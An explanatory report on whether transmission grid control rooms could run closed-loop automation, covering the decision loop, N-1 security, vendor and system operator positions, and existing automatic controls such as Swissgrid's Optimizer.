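# Closed-loop automation of grid control rooms: why operators keep humans in the loop despite technical feasibility

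## What a transmission control room does and what it means to close the loop

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power plants, wind farms and solar parks to cities, large factories and the local networks that supply everyone else. The organisation that runs such a grid, or the electricity market on it, is called the system operator. In Europe this is a transmission system operator (TSO), and in North America it is often an independent system operator (ISO) or regional transmission organisation (RTO). Day and night, its control-room operators monitor the grid on screens and issue or approve the actions that keep it running.

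In closed-loop automation, software measures the state of the grid, decides what to do and does it without a person approving each action. Some tasks are already automated this way. Some software vendors describe much broader automation as within reach, while system operators generally want a person to keep the final decision. Those positions are hard to weigh without knowing what control room staff do.

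### A shift in the control room

An alternating-current grid stores almost no energy of its own, so generation has to match consumption second by second. When generation falls short, the frequency drops below its nominal 50 or 60 hertz. Automatic controls correct small errors, and control-room operators deal with larger ones, for example when the wind dies two hours earlier than forecast. Operators also keep the flow on every line and transformer low enough to prevent overheating, and the voltage at every substation within a permitted band.

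Control-room operators spend much of the day on outages, which are usually planned. When a crew needs a line de-energized for repairs, the operator checks that the grid can manage without it, opens the switches in a set order, and reverses the sequence when the crew has finished. Other outages are unplanned. If lightning strikes a line and automatic protection disconnects it, the operator has to work out what is out of service, whether it can be restored, and what the grid can no longer withstand in the meantime. After a blackout, operators work on restoration, which means restarting plants and reconnecting customers piece by piece without overloading what has just come back.

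In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a December 2025 talk from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, Kroposki divides the work into day-ahead scheduling, dispatch during the day, and emergency operation. He says operators most need help in emergencies. One reason is the number of alarms. He puts an alarm flood at 1,000 an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Many of these alarms will result from the same few events.

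Much of this work is no longer manual. In *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition*, Marot, Kelly and colleagues (2022), several of whom work for the French and Dutch system operators, recall a time when people dispatched generation and forecast demand by hand. By their account, operators in most control centres still manually carry out switching, study planned outages, and step in for unplanned outages and emergencies, and they also do logging and staff management that add little to anyone's understanding of the grid. Marot and colleagues expect operators to move away from real-time control and towards planning the hours ahead, much as pilots came to plan a route and leave the steering to an autopilot.

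### From measurement to action

A control room responds to a change on the grid in a series of steps. The timings below come from *Next-Generation Grid Monitoring and Control*, a 2018 brief by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry. They vary from one system operator to another.

1. Sensors in the substations measure voltages, currents and power flows. Contacts on each circuit breaker, the switch that can interrupt a live line, show whether it is open or closed.
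2. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) brings these readings to the control room. Measured values arrive every 2 to 10 seconds. A change of status, such as a breaker opening, normally goes out without intentional delay.
3. State estimation turns the readings, which are redundant in some places and wrong or missing in others, into one consistent picture of voltages and flows. It runs in the energy management system (EMS), the control room's main analysis software.
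4. Contingency analysis takes that picture and simulates the loss of one line, transformer or generator after another. It repeats every 1 to 15 minutes and produces a list of the limits that each loss would break.
5. Someone chooses a remedial action, a change that removes a violation or prevents one. Here the control-room operator decides, using the contingency results and any guidelines that engineers have written in advance for that situation.
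6. The command goes out. For a breaker it can travel back through SCADA. For a power plant or another company's equipment it is often an instruction, by telephone or electronic message, to a person at the other end.
7. Fresh measurements confirm the result, or fail to. The control-room operator checks that the breaker has moved and the flow has fallen, and that the next contingency run no longer shows the problem.

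Measurement, estimation and contingency analysis run continuously without anyone's approval. An operator then chooses an action, authorises the command and judges whether it worked. Most of the loop is therefore already automatic, and the argument over closing it is about the fairly short part between the analysis and the command.

Kroposki uses the psychologist Gary Klein's model of rapid expert decisions to describe how control-room operators work. The operator compares the situation with a similar past case, tests the idea in a study or simulation, and then issues a redispatch or another operating instruction. Marot and colleagues prefer the "decision ladder" of the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, which runs from observing and diagnosing through predicting consequences and weighing options to planning and executing a procedure. Novices work through every step, while experienced operators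 skip some. But Marot and colleagues object that the ladder treats one task at a time, when a voltage problem may be connected to a planned outage and a generator that is behaving oddly.

The G-PST Consortium's *Vision for the Control Room of the Future*, which EPRI wrote with six system operators from Australia, the United States, Ireland, Denmark and Britain, reports that decision support (software that identifies a risk and suggests what to do about it) has so far had limited use in control rooms. People still plan, simulate and carry out most of these decisions themselves.

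Issuing the command can also be awkward, because the system operator does not always own the equipment. Some of the consortium's members control voltage by asking the network's owner, or a company in the market, to take a certain action or meet a target level. Closing the loop in their control rooms would require a machine-readable agreement between two organisations as well as better software in one of them.

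### How much time there is

The same grid needs decisions on timescales that differ by a factor of many millions.

| Timescale | What happens | Who or what decides now |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 80 milliseconds | Protection relays detect a short circuit on an extra-high-voltage line and open its breakers, within three to four cycles of the alternating current | The relays |
| Seconds | Generators and central frequency control correct the balance of supply and demand | Automatic controllers |
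| 5 to 15 minutes | A new economic dispatch sets the output of power plants within the grid's limits | Software calculates; control-room operators supervise and, in many places, approve or adjust |
| Minutes to hours | Redispatch, switching and other remedial actions | Control-room operators |
| Days to a year | Planning of outages | Planning staff, with a last check in the control room on the day |

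Nobody proposes requiring human approval for the controls in the top rows, because a relay that waited for approval would leave a short circuit burning for minutes. EPRI expects fast controls to handle more situations as grids lose heavy spinning generators, since a grid with less inertia has a frequency that changes faster after a disturbance. Getting data to the control centre, recognising the threat and sending a command back may then take longer than the time available.

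Demand is now adding to the problem. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects from Large Load* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), describes large new customers whose consumption drops or oscillates within seconds, leaving the control room little or no time to respond. People have to decide how to handle such events in advance, when they set the rules for automatic controls.

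Outage planning, at the other end of the table, leaves plenty of time for human review. The dispute is over the decisions in between, made within minutes, where a person can still act but may be the slowest part of the process.

### The N-1 rule and a worked example

Control-room operators make most of their difficult decisions about events that have not happened, because the grid must stay within its operational security limits after the loss of any single major element. This rule, called N-1 security, is legally binding in the European Union under its guideline on transmission system operation. The system operator keeps a list of contingencies to test, and the contingency analysis in the energy management system (EMS) checks whether the grid would stay within those limits after each one.

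Take two identical parallel lines, each with a rating of 1,000 MW, that form the only connection between a windy region and a city. Together they carry 1,400 MW, so each carries 700 MW, or 70% of its rating. Every measurement on the screen looks healthy. If one line trips, however, the whole 1,400 MW moves to the other almost at once:

1,400 MW ÷ 1,000 MW = 140% of its rating.

The surviving line heats up and sags. If nothing changes, it may touch a tree or its protection may disconnect it, and the city would then lose the full 1,400 MW. Without remedial action, the pair can securely carry only 1,000 MW, half their combined rating, so the present flow is 400 MW too high.

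The control-room operator can deal with those 400 MW in two ways, and the choice matters for automation. The operator can reduce the flow to 1,000 MW now, which is safe but expensive because it means paying every hour to replace cheap wind power in case of a fault that will probably not occur. Or the operator can leave some of the 400 MW in place and act only if a line trips. This works because a conductor takes time to heat, and the EU guideline allows temporary overloads within a defined size and duration if they do no physical damage.

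Suppose each line may carry 1,200 MW for 15 minutes. The control-room operator then has to remove 200 MW in advance and can leave the other 200 MW until after a fault. If the city power plant that replaces the wind power can raise its output by 20 MW a minute, it needs ten of the fifteen minutes. The operator has the remaining five to notice the trip, choose a response and get the instruction through. (The overload allowance and ramp rate are invented; real ones depend on the line, the weather and the plant.) A faster decision would let the system operator rely on slower plants or a shorter overload, which is a large part of the economic case for closing the loop.

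The timing of remedial actions also affects the official state of the grid. Under the guideline, a system is in the normal state if it would remain within limits after any listed contingency, counting the available remedial actions. If those actions would not suffice, the system is in the alert state, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. Once a limit is broken, it is in the emergency state. The same 1,200 MW on the two lines can therefore count as normal or alert, depending on whether a remedial action will arrive in time.

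To deal with the two lines, the control-room operator could draw on the four types of action that EPRI names: changing generation, curtailing power transfers, switching equipment in or out, and adjusting voltage settings.

- Redispatch lowers output in the windy region and raises it in the city. In this example every megawatt moved takes a megawatt off the lines. In a meshed grid, where power has other routes, perhaps only half of it would have crossed the overloaded line, and relieving 400 MW would then take 800 MW of redispatch.
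- Curtailing a transfer works the same way when the power belongs to a sale between neighbouring areas, but it involves the neighbour.
- Switching changes the topology, the way lines, transformers and busbars connect to one another. It cannot help here unless a further route exists, such as a third line that is out for maintenance and that the crew could return to service early.
- Voltage adjustments do little for the 400 MW, though they may be necessary anyway, because a heavily loaded line pulls down the voltage at the far end.
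- Disconnecting customers in the city, which engineers call load shedding, is the last resort.

The control-room operator on shift makes the choice, within limits that others have set. NERC's *Transmission Operations*, a mandatory standard in North America, requires the organisation that operates the transmission system to act to maintain reliability, through its own actions or by issuing operating instructions to others. In Europe, regional coordination centres also recommend remedial actions, which a transmission system operator (TSO) can refuse. The EU guideline requires the centres to report each year how often TSOs refused and why.

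The control-room operator's work continues after the overload is gone. With one of the two lines out of service, the operator starts again from the new topology, because the grid has to be ready for the next loss, which might be the other line. The rule also has a gap that experienced staff know well. If the two lines hang on the same towers, one collapse takes out both, and a test that considers one loss at a time would miss this. The guideline separately classes several losses with a common cause as an "exceptional contingency".

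### Degrees of human involvement

Suppose software has found a good solution to the two-line problem, which is to lower the wind farms' output by 400 MW and raise the city plant's output by the same amount. What happens next depends on how the system operator has set up the software.

In advisory mode, which engineers also call open loop, the recommendation appears on a screen. The control-room operator decides whether to follow it and issues the instructions. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the system operator for most of Texas, describes machine-learning tools of this type, which give operators real-time recommendations to help them decide faster.

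Human in the loop is the broader term. It means that no action takes place until a person approves it, which includes advisory mode but also software that is connected to the controls and acts once someone clicks to approve. Kroposki's slides show an alarm assistant that requires a yes or no before it redispatches generation. Approving by click may save several minutes of telephone calls. It may also reduce the person's role to a quick glance, so the amount of human judgement can vary widely between systems that both have a human in the loop.

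With a human on the loop, the software sends new settings to the plants by itself while the control-room operator watches and can stop or reverse the change. How useful this supervision is depends on how quickly the action happens. The operator has a fair chance of catching a mistake during a ten-minute change in generation, but no chance of catching one before a breaker opens, though the operator may be able to close it again.

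In a closed loop, software measures, decides and acts without a person approving each action. A human on the loop may supervise it, or nobody may be watching. The loop may also be closed only under stated conditions, called an operating envelope. For example, the system operator could let software move up to 200 MW between named plants in ordinary weather but require it to hand over to a person in a storm or when measurements are missing.

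Marot and colleagues would keep manual confirmation for non-trivial decisions, partly because approving actions helps operators stay aware of what is happening on the grid. They can imagine dropping it where the response has to be fast, possibly in some emergencies, and where an automated process has consistently produced the expected result. A process for handling emergencies may meet the first condition but not the second, because emergencies are rare and it will have had few chances to build a record.

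"Full automation" of a control room therefore covers many functions. The G-PST Consortium lists fourteen under manual, automatic and emergency control, from generation dispatch and automatic reclosing of lines to restarting the grid after a blackout. It also tracks projects at its member organisations, and lists automatic voltage control, automatic execution of switching commands and a full closed-loop "autopilot" separately.

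The consortium also sorts tasks by the thinking they require, again following Rasmussen. It rates following a dispatch signal as easy to automate, a switching procedure as challenging, and emergency response, which rests on experience, as difficult. These ratings are the judgement of people in the industry and are not based on measurements. They are also not entirely consistent, because the accompanying text calls rule-based work such as switching "ideal for automation". But the differences between tasks are real. In the two-line example, software that calculates the 400 MW correctly every time has automated one step of one function. A system operator would have to decide separately whether it should also send the instruction, recall the maintenance crew from the third line or cut power to part of the city, and could reasonably reach a different answer for each.

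## What software vendors and system operators say about full automation

Vendors of control-room software favor the word "autonomous", while system operators tend to avoid it. Their positions on who approves an action on the transmission grid today are closer than this difference in wording suggests. The large European and North American vendors present autonomy as a future goal, and the products they now advertise for transmission control rooms mostly inform or advise a person. Public statements by named vendors or system operators that a full closed loop is technically possible now are hard to find. Chinese grid companies may speak about it differently.

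### What the vendors promise

GE Vernova, the energy company that split off from General Electric, launched a package called GridOS for Transmission on 9 June 2026. In its announcement, GE Vernova (2026) called software the only mechanism that can address "a coordination problem that is beyond human scale", but the package assists operators rather than replacing them. It combines the energy management system with forecasts, stability monitoring and line ratings that change with the weather, so that control-room operators no longer have to reconcile several systems before they act.

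The company's product marketing manager, Kaveti (2026), in *From Fragmented Systems to One Coordinated Transmission Grid*, describes three levels at which a utility can adopt it:

- Level 1, "Reliable & Resilient Grid", covers monitoring and control, a common set of data, the weather-dependent line ratings and short-term forecasts.
- Level 2, "Optimized Grid", adds calculations that look for better power flows, voltage settings and switching. Kaveti writes that these "allow operators to improve network performance".
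- Level 3, "Intelligent Grid", adds functions for restoring the grid after a blackout, closer tracking of inertia and disturbances, and links to electricity markets and small generators.

Kaveti does not describe software that acts without approval at any of these levels. A utility that bought software for all three levels would have a faster and better-informed control room, but people would still be in charge.

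GE Vernova did use "autonomous" that same day, but for distribution, the lower-voltage local networks. One of two white papers it released with the product describes software that finds a fault, isolates the damaged section and restores power to everyone else in seconds instead of minutes. A mistake on a local line may leave a few streets dark. On the transmission grid, it can push power onto neighbouring lines and overload them one after another, so success in distribution is only weak evidence that the same automation would work in transmission.

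Siemens has made similar promises to transmission and distribution operators, and its wording has barely changed in two years. In August 2024 it announced software for transmission system operators that was "paving the way towards more flexible and autonomous grid management", as reprinted in AltEnergyMag's *Siemens strengthens Gridscale X offering, enabling TSOs to accelerate the energy transition*. When Siemens launched a product for distribution companies in November 2025, Sabine Erlinghagen, who heads its grid software business, spoke of "tomorrow's autonomous energy landscape". On its 2026 product page, Siemens still expects the platform to "pave the way for autonomous grids".

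The newest AI that Siemens showed for transmission is for planning studies rather than control-room operation. Erlinghagen presented this "agentic" AI, software that carries out a series of steps towards a goal by itself, at the company's Amsterdam conference in May 2026. Siemens' *Grid Software Summit 2026* (2026) reports that it speeds up the overall planning process by up to 50%. Engineers do such studies long before anyone operates the equipment, so they have time to find mistakes.

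Hitachi Energy comes closest to promising autonomy in the control room itself. In *Command complexity. Power control*, a post of 18 August, the company's head of strategy for network control names "the path toward autonomous operations" as one of three pillars of its software and refers to "supervised autonomy" (Moulin, 2026). Moulin also promises that AI will keep operators "firmly in control and always in the loop", but supervised autonomy normally means a human on the loop, not in it. Moulin may mean approval now and supervision later, but gives no date for the change and does not list the actions it would cover. The post's only performance figure is a score of 98.5% for state estimation at EWEC, a utility in Abu Dhabi. This measures how accurately the software describes the grid, not how well it would choose a remedial action.

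OATI, an American company that supplies software to system operators, advertises "full operator-in-the-loop autonomy" on its product page, *AI for grid operators*, and lists an "Autonomy Agent" among the components of its AI Genie software. Khuhro, the company's senior vice president, explains the term in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of a panel at the 2026 general meeting of the IEEE Power & Energy Society, a professional body for engineers. According to Khuhro, the autonomous agents combine analysis, monitoring and advice, and an event on the grid can trigger them. So the software can start an analysis without being asked, but a person decides how to act on it. Khuhro also lists "human-in-the-loop by design" as a defining feature of the kind of AI that OATI sells. OATI convened and moderated the panel, so the article is better evidence of what the company claims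 than of how well the product works.

Schneider Electric describes an advisory mode and does not call it autonomy. In February 2026 the head of its digital grid business said the company was working with utilities to turn predictions of wildfire and severe weather into "switching plans and guided workflows". According to EEPower's *Schneider Expands Grid Operations Stack With Digital Twin*, the company wants its grid operations update to shorten the delay between receiving information from the field and making decisions in the control room.

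*The Control Room of the Future*, published by the consultancy Capgemini in February 2025, makes the most explicit call for full automation. It argues that modern grids need a new type of control room that enables "innovative functions and full automation". This claim is about what grids need and does not establish whether software can provide it.

Two vendors were more cautious in a podcast that *AI in smart grids* (Park, 2026) summarises. Ralf Blumenthal of Siemens said the industry must be "very selective" about where it uses AI. Linda-Maria Wadman of Plexigrid, a grid software company, predicted that adoption would start with advisory systems and move towards closed-loop control over time. She expects AI to take many years to deliver its full potential on the grid.

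Vendors have a commercial reason to talk this way. Their customers are system operators and utilities, whose control-room staff would have to accept the product. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and Becejac, 2023), a report from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes those staff as "traditionally hesitant" about new tools and automation. A vendor that offered to replace them would struggle to sell its product, and one that never mentioned autonomy might look behind its competitors. "Autonomous, with the operator in control" avoids both problems. The modest product descriptions therefore don't prove that the software can't do more.

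### What the system operators want

PJM, which runs the grid and wholesale market in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C., has most clearly rejected full automation. After PJM's first summit on applying AI, its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* on 19 October, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid", and called operator discretion "more important than ever". Khan wants to use AI to plan outages, improve forecasts, check how well power plants follow dispatch and assess the health of transformers. PJM already uses a Google tool to review applications from new power plants. Two years earlier, in *Insights From PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), PJM said AI had "enormous potential" that would not be realized overnight. Its interest in AI has grown since then,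 but it still leaves decisions to people.

Other system operators, including ERCOT, also treat AI as a source of advice. *AI in Power Systems* (2024), by ISON, a network of system operators from several countries, uses the phrase "automated decision support". At the IEEE panel in Montreal, the California system operator presented a tool that reviews outage requests but leaves the final decision to its human reviewers. Vikas Singhvi of EPRI described a future control room in which AI helps people understand, decide and act, with manual control preserved throughout.

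About 70 executives and engineers from utilities, system operators and technology companies reached much the same view at a private roundtable led by Stanford University, EPRI, the European industry association Eurelectric and Terna, the Italian transmission system operator. They agreed that the near-term opportunity was in helping engineers and operators work faster, not replacing them, according to *Electric utilities can use AI to improve service*, by Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative. The organisers promised not to attribute comments, so people had less reason to repeat their employer's public position, but a summary of what the participants agreed on also leaves out any dissent. Participants wanted more caution with AI for operations than with AI for office work, such as searching documents. They also thought that the AI model was rarely the only obstacle, and blamed data scattered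 across old systems. Utilities at GE Vernova's June conference had the same complaint, according to the company's *Four Key Takeaways from the Orchestrate 2026 GridOS Event* (2026).

T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption* reports that staff from Dominion Energy, Duquesne Light and Southern Company called for human oversight at another IEEE event in 2026. They were mainly discussing AI that looks for defects in photographs of power lines. A crew can check a suspected defect before anyone acts on it, so their views have little bearing on software that would switch a live line.

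System operators also have an interest in keeping human approval, because they answer for blackouts. If software misjudges the two-line problem and the city loses 1,400 MW, the system operator will face an inquiry whose first question will be why nobody approved the action. If it keeps human approval and has to hold back an extra 200 MW of wind power to allow for the slower response, the cost is spread unnoticed across thousands of electricity bills. A system operator in that position would prefer human approval even if the software were somewhat better than its staff. Neither Khan nor the Stanford summary cites a test in which human approval prevented errors, so their statements are good evidence of what system operators will accept but not of what is safest. Some people at PJM see the risk of too much caution. Le Xie, a PJM board member, asked the October summit how to balance risk against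 value, and Khan came away with the answer that "caution cannot be paralysis".

### The reliability body's position

NERC, which writes North America's mandatory reliability standards, sided with operators in a non-binding white paper in November 2024. It said the control-room operator should have the final input when AI contributes to a real-time decision, partly because of how people behave when they work with automation. NERC is responsible for grid reliability and does not pay for redispatch or wasted wind power, so it has less reason than a market operator to consider the cost of delay.

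That still appears to be NERC's position two years later. Its more recent work on AI has been about data centres as customers. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that in November 2026 NERC and PJM each sent proposals on large computing loads to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards. In July, a FERC commissioner praised grid software in FERC's *Open Letter to Technical Conference Participants* (2026) for making the grid more efficient, affordable and reliable, but this was one commissioner's view of software in general, not a policy on closed-loop control.

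### Three meanings of "feasible"

People who call full automation feasible may mean that an algorithm exists, that it works on a real grid, or that someone has shown it to be safe in rare events, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

An algorithm exists if software can produce an acceptable answer in a simulation or demonstration. *AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid* (Knuckey, 2026), an opinion column in a trade newspaper, describes an example from GlobalLogic, a software company owned by Hitachi. An operator instructed the AI in a digital copy of a substation to open a disconnector, a switch that isolates equipment but cannot safely interrupt a heavy current. The AI rejected the command because a circuit breaker had to open first. It had taken this rule from the utility's written procedure, without a programmer coding it. The demonstration shows that software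 can extract and apply a safety rule, but it involved only one rule, and GlobalLogic was still developing the system.

GlobalLogic's staff are wary of going further with ordinary language models. Yuriy Yuzifovich, its chief technology officer for enterprise AI, told Knuckey that a model searching a company's documents is right most of the time, but "you don't know when" it is wrong. Knuckey draws four requirements from such conversations: the software should give the same answer every time, rest on structured knowledge, flag questions it cannot answer, and show its reasoning. These are sensible, but software that gives the same wrong answer every time would still meet the first requirement.

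Working on a real grid is harder, because measurements go missing, the topology changes and some of the equipment belongs to other companies. Few AI products had reached that stage by early 2026. DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* (2026), from the organisers of a trade conference that February, described market-ready applications as limited so far to "the low-hanging fruit". The Californian outage tool has since gone into daily use, which shows that AI can help review outage requests on a real grid. But the reviewers can discard a bad recommendation before it affects the grid, so a good record in advisory mode doesn't show how often the software would have done harm without them.

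Safety in rare events is the hardest to show, and the reason is arithmetic. Suppose software has a probability *p* of failing in any one serious emergency. The chance that it gets through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below *p*, a system operator needs a clean record long enough to bring that chance down to 5%, which works out at roughly

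*n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*.

For a failure rate below one in 1,000, the formula requires about 3,000 emergencies in a row without a failure. A control room with ten emergencies a year, a number invented for illustration, would need 300 years. The formula also assumes that emergencies are alike and independent, which they are not. A simulator can run 3,000 cases far sooner, but only the kinds its designers thought to include.

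No human crew has such a record either, so a system operator that demanded this proof only from software would be applying a double standard. When asked how to test for critical events that a model misses, the Montreal panellists recommended comparing the model's results with those of established methods, validating each use separately, and keeping people in the loop as a second line of defence. Keeping people in the loop lets a system operator use software before anyone has proved it safe, provided that those people catch what the software misses.

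## Control functions that already act without approval

Some software on the transmission grid has acted for decades without anyone approving each action. It adjusts power plant output every few seconds, corrects voltages, disconnects generators after a fault and, as a last resort, cuts off customers. System operators automated most of these functions because a person could not act fast enough.

### Balancing supply and demand

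When a large power plant fails, reserves at other plants make up the lost output in layers. The *Balancing Roadmap*, published in February 2026 by the Swiss transmission system operator, Swissgrid, gives the timings. Plants that provide primary reserve measure the frequency themselves and respond in full within 30 seconds, without a signal from Swissgrid. Secondary reserve follows a signal that Swissgrid sends every second, and takes up to five minutes. For tertiary reserve, Swissgrid instructs the plant at least two and a half minutes before it begins to change its output, and the plant then has ten minutes to finish.

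The software behind the secondary layer is called automatic generation control. It works from a single number, the area control error (ACE), which shows how far one system operator's area is from doing its share:

ACE = (NIₐ − NIₛ) − 10B(Fₐ − Fₛ)

NIₐ is the area's actual net export in megawatts and NIₛ the scheduled one. Fₐ and Fₛ are the actual and scheduled frequency in hertz. B, the frequency bias, is the change in output expected from the area for each 0.1 Hz of frequency change. It is negative because output should rise when frequency falls, and the factor of 10 converts it to whole hertz. (The North American version also has a small correction for metering errors.)

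Suppose an area exports 50 MW more than scheduled, its bias is −100 MW per 0.1 Hz, and the frequency is 0.02 Hz low:

ACE = 50 − 10 × (−100) × (−0.02) = 50 − 20 = 30 MW.

The area owes its neighbours 20 MW of the extra 50 MW as help while the frequency is low, so the software lowers output by the other 30 MW. If the area were exporting only 20 MW extra, its error would be zero, and the software would leave that help in place until the area with the shortage had corrected it.

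The software smooths the error so that plants do not respond to every brief fluctuation, and divides the correction among plants that have sold reserve. New measurements show within seconds whether the error is shrinking. The software can use only the reserve that the system operator has bought, and it does not account for which lines the power will flow over. If an important measurement fails, control is usually suspended and the plants stay at their last settings until a control-room operator resolves the problem.

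### Dispatch every few minutes

Security-constrained economic dispatch looks for the cheapest plant outputs that keep the grid N-1 secure, typically every five minutes. If plant *i* offers power at price *cᵢ* and produces *pᵢ*, the software minimises

*c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … + cₙpₙ*

while matching forecast demand and keeping every plant within its range and ramp rate. For every line and every contingency on the list, it must also satisfy

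flow on the line after the contingency ≤ the line's limit.

This last condition would hold the two parallel lines in the earlier example to a flow that one of them could survive alone.

North American markets send the resulting targets to the plants electronically. In some control rooms a person approves each solution first, and in others it goes out unless someone intervenes. Operators also change the result by adjusting the inputs, for example by correcting a demand forecast or lowering a line's limit.

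In Europe, software chooses between balancing bids in a similar way. The German system operators rank bids for secondary and tertiary balancing energy by price and call the cheapest first, according to their page *Optimizations from MARI/PICASSO*. Two European platforms do the same across borders, PICASSO for secondary energy and MARI for tertiary, within the exchanges that each system operator permits.

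Such software depends on sensible bids. APG (2025), the Austrian system operator, reported unusual bids from Germany on PICASSO from midnight to 10:45 on 23 October 2025, which at times caused sharp swings in the price of secondary energy. These swings occurred even though the software ranked the bids correctly.

### Swissgrid's Optimizer

Swissgrid has automated the decision of when to call tertiary energy, which its control-room operators used to make by hand. Secondary energy responds automatically to any imbalance, but it is expensive, and heavy use leaves less of it for a sudden plant failure. Tertiary energy is cheaper but slow, so it has to be ordered before the full imbalance is visible. According to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*, the company uses tertiary energy first and keeps secondary energy for critical situations, and operators have hardly any time to work out which is the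 better choice.

The Optimizer forecasts the imbalance and market prices over the short term, compares the two products, and activates tertiary bids when that looks cheaper. According to a Swissgrid job advert, *Intern Machine Learning & Automation* (2025), machine-learning models forecast the need for balancing energy. Swissgrid's public descriptions do not give the type of model or the size of its errors. *Analysis of the French system imbalance* (2025), a study of the same forecasting problem in France, suggests that such a model can use the imbalance from a few minutes to a day earlier, and errors in the forecasts of consumption, wind and solar power.

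The Optimizer grew out of several master's theses, and control room staff, who had activated balancing energy for decades, were sceptical of it at first, according to Steiner's post *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* on Swissgrid's blog. They hardly used it, partly because it took too much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to help them use it more, and the teams then agreed to try full automation. According to the roadmap, the Optimizer had been in use since May 2024 and went onto autopilot in April 2025. Steiner describes the project's goal at that point as the highest possible usage rate. He does not mention a test comparing the software's choices with those of experienced staff.

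Swissgrid's documents differ on how much the Optimizer does alone. The *Annual Report 2025* says it makes "recommendations", whereas Steiner says it selects and activates energy fully automatically. In its results for 2025, Swissgrid (2026) says the software activates the best product automatically "up to a certain threshold", but does not say what the threshold is. Most likely, the Optimizer acts alone below the threshold and a person decides above it.

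Steiner writes that control-room operators regularly check and categorise the results, so they are on the loop rather than in it. An operator who spots a bad order has little time to stop it, because a plant may start responding two and a half minutes later. However, each delivery period lasts only 15 minutes, which limits how long a mistake can continue.

Swissgrid puts the saving in 2025 at about €20 million. The figures in ElCom's *Potenza di regolazione ed energia di regolazione 2025* (2026), a report by the Swiss electricity regulator, show a shift from secondary to tertiary energy that year:

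| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary energy | 339 GWh, CHF 111.9 million | 259 GWh, CHF 67.4 million |
| Tertiary energy | 772 GWh, CHF 128.8 million | 902 GWh, CHF 109.9 million |
| Total cost | CHF 240.6 million | CHF 177.3 million |

At average 2025 prices, secondary energy cost about CHF 260 per megawatt-hour and tertiary energy about CHF 122, so replacing 80 GWh of secondary energy with tertiary would save about CHF 11 million. Swissgrid's larger figure is still plausible, because the secondary energy it avoids is probably the most expensive. But the Optimizer was not the only cause of the CHF 63 million fall, because ElCom also capped the price of secondary energy in 2025, the area's imbalances shrank, and tertiary energy became cheaper.

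ElCom has also looked at days when balancing went badly. In ElCom's *Besondere Ereignisse in der Regelzone Schweiz im Jahr 2025* (2026), the Optimizer comes up in three of the ten cases:

- On 3 February, Switzerland called more than 200 MW of secondary and of tertiary energy in opposite directions within a short time. ElCom asks whether the Optimizer had acted badly.
- On 2 March, solar output was below forecast until about 13:00, when the weather changed and it rose above forecast. Calls for extra tertiary energy continued although Switzerland now had a surplus, and about 300 MW of secondary energy had to work against them. ElCom says the Optimizer may have played a part.
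- On 6 September, France asked Switzerland for emergency help with 400 MW of surplus power, which used the same tertiary bids that Switzerland needed for itself. Switzerland doubled its own call at 14:00, and the price passed €6,000 per megawatt-hour, the highest of the year. ElCom warns that if the Optimizer does not take such calls into account, choosing tertiary energy can add costs that are missing from its calculation.

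The first two cases happened before the autopilot started, when a person still decided whether to use the tool's advice. If the Optimizer did contribute to them, human approval did not prevent it. The September case raises a different concern, that software can minimise its assigned cost and still increase the total bill.

On 2 March the secondary reserve corrected the error automatically, so the mistake cost money but did not threaten the frequency. That protection makes the Optimizer fairly safe to automate, even though it acts on a forecast rather than a measured error, as automatic generation control does. The Optimizer also chooses only among bids that plants have already offered. When part of the Swiss grid was overloaded on 20 August, Swissgrid blocked tertiary bids from plants near the bottleneck because activating them could have worsened the overload.

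### Emergency actions after a fault

A remedial action scheme detects a particular fault and responds with a prepared action, usually in a fraction of a second. Engineers simulate the fault in advance and work out, for example, which generators to disconnect if two specific lines fail while carrying more than a certain flow. Control-room operators, or software that monitors the flow, arm the scheme when the flow exceeds that level. The lines that carry hydropower from the north-western United States to California rely on such a scheme. If they fail, it disconnects generators in the north before the surplus power can destabilise the rest of the western grid.

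These schemes can let existing lines carry much more power, but how well they work depends on the studies behind them. On 8 September 2011, during a blackout in southern California, Arizona and northern Mexico, an automatic scheme near the San Onofre nuclear plant separated San Diego from the grid to the north. The official inquiry found that the scheme's owner had not coordinated it with other protection and had not realised that both reactors would shut down after it acted. North American rules now require regular reviews of remedial action schemes, including the effects of one operating when it should not.

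In under-frequency load shedding, relays in local substations measure the frequency and disconnect blocks of customers when it falls past set levels. In continental Europe, they disconnect the first mandatory block at 49.0 Hz and the last at 48.0 Hz, by which point they have disconnected roughly 45% of demand. The relays don't need to contact the control room, so they still work when communications fail.

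The relays detect falling frequency but not its cause. They could not stop the Iberian blackout of April 2025, in which excessive voltage was the main problem. On a sunny afternoon, a neighbourhood with rooftop solar may be sending power to the grid, and disconnecting it then makes the shortage worse.

Neither function is easy to reverse. Control-room operators may need hours to reconnect everyone, and a large thermal plant can take just as long to restart. System operators accept this because the alternative is a wider collapse within seconds.

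### Coordinated voltage control

Each large generator has a regulator that holds the generator's voltage steady, but these regulators do not coordinate with one another. France began adding a layer above them around 1980. It divided the grid into zones and chose a "pilot" substation in each whose voltage represents the surrounding area. Software compares that voltage with its target and sends all participating plants in the zone the same signal, which sets the share of their available reactive power they should supply. Reactive power supports voltage but delivers no usable energy. At 40%, a plant that can supply 200 megavars provides 80.

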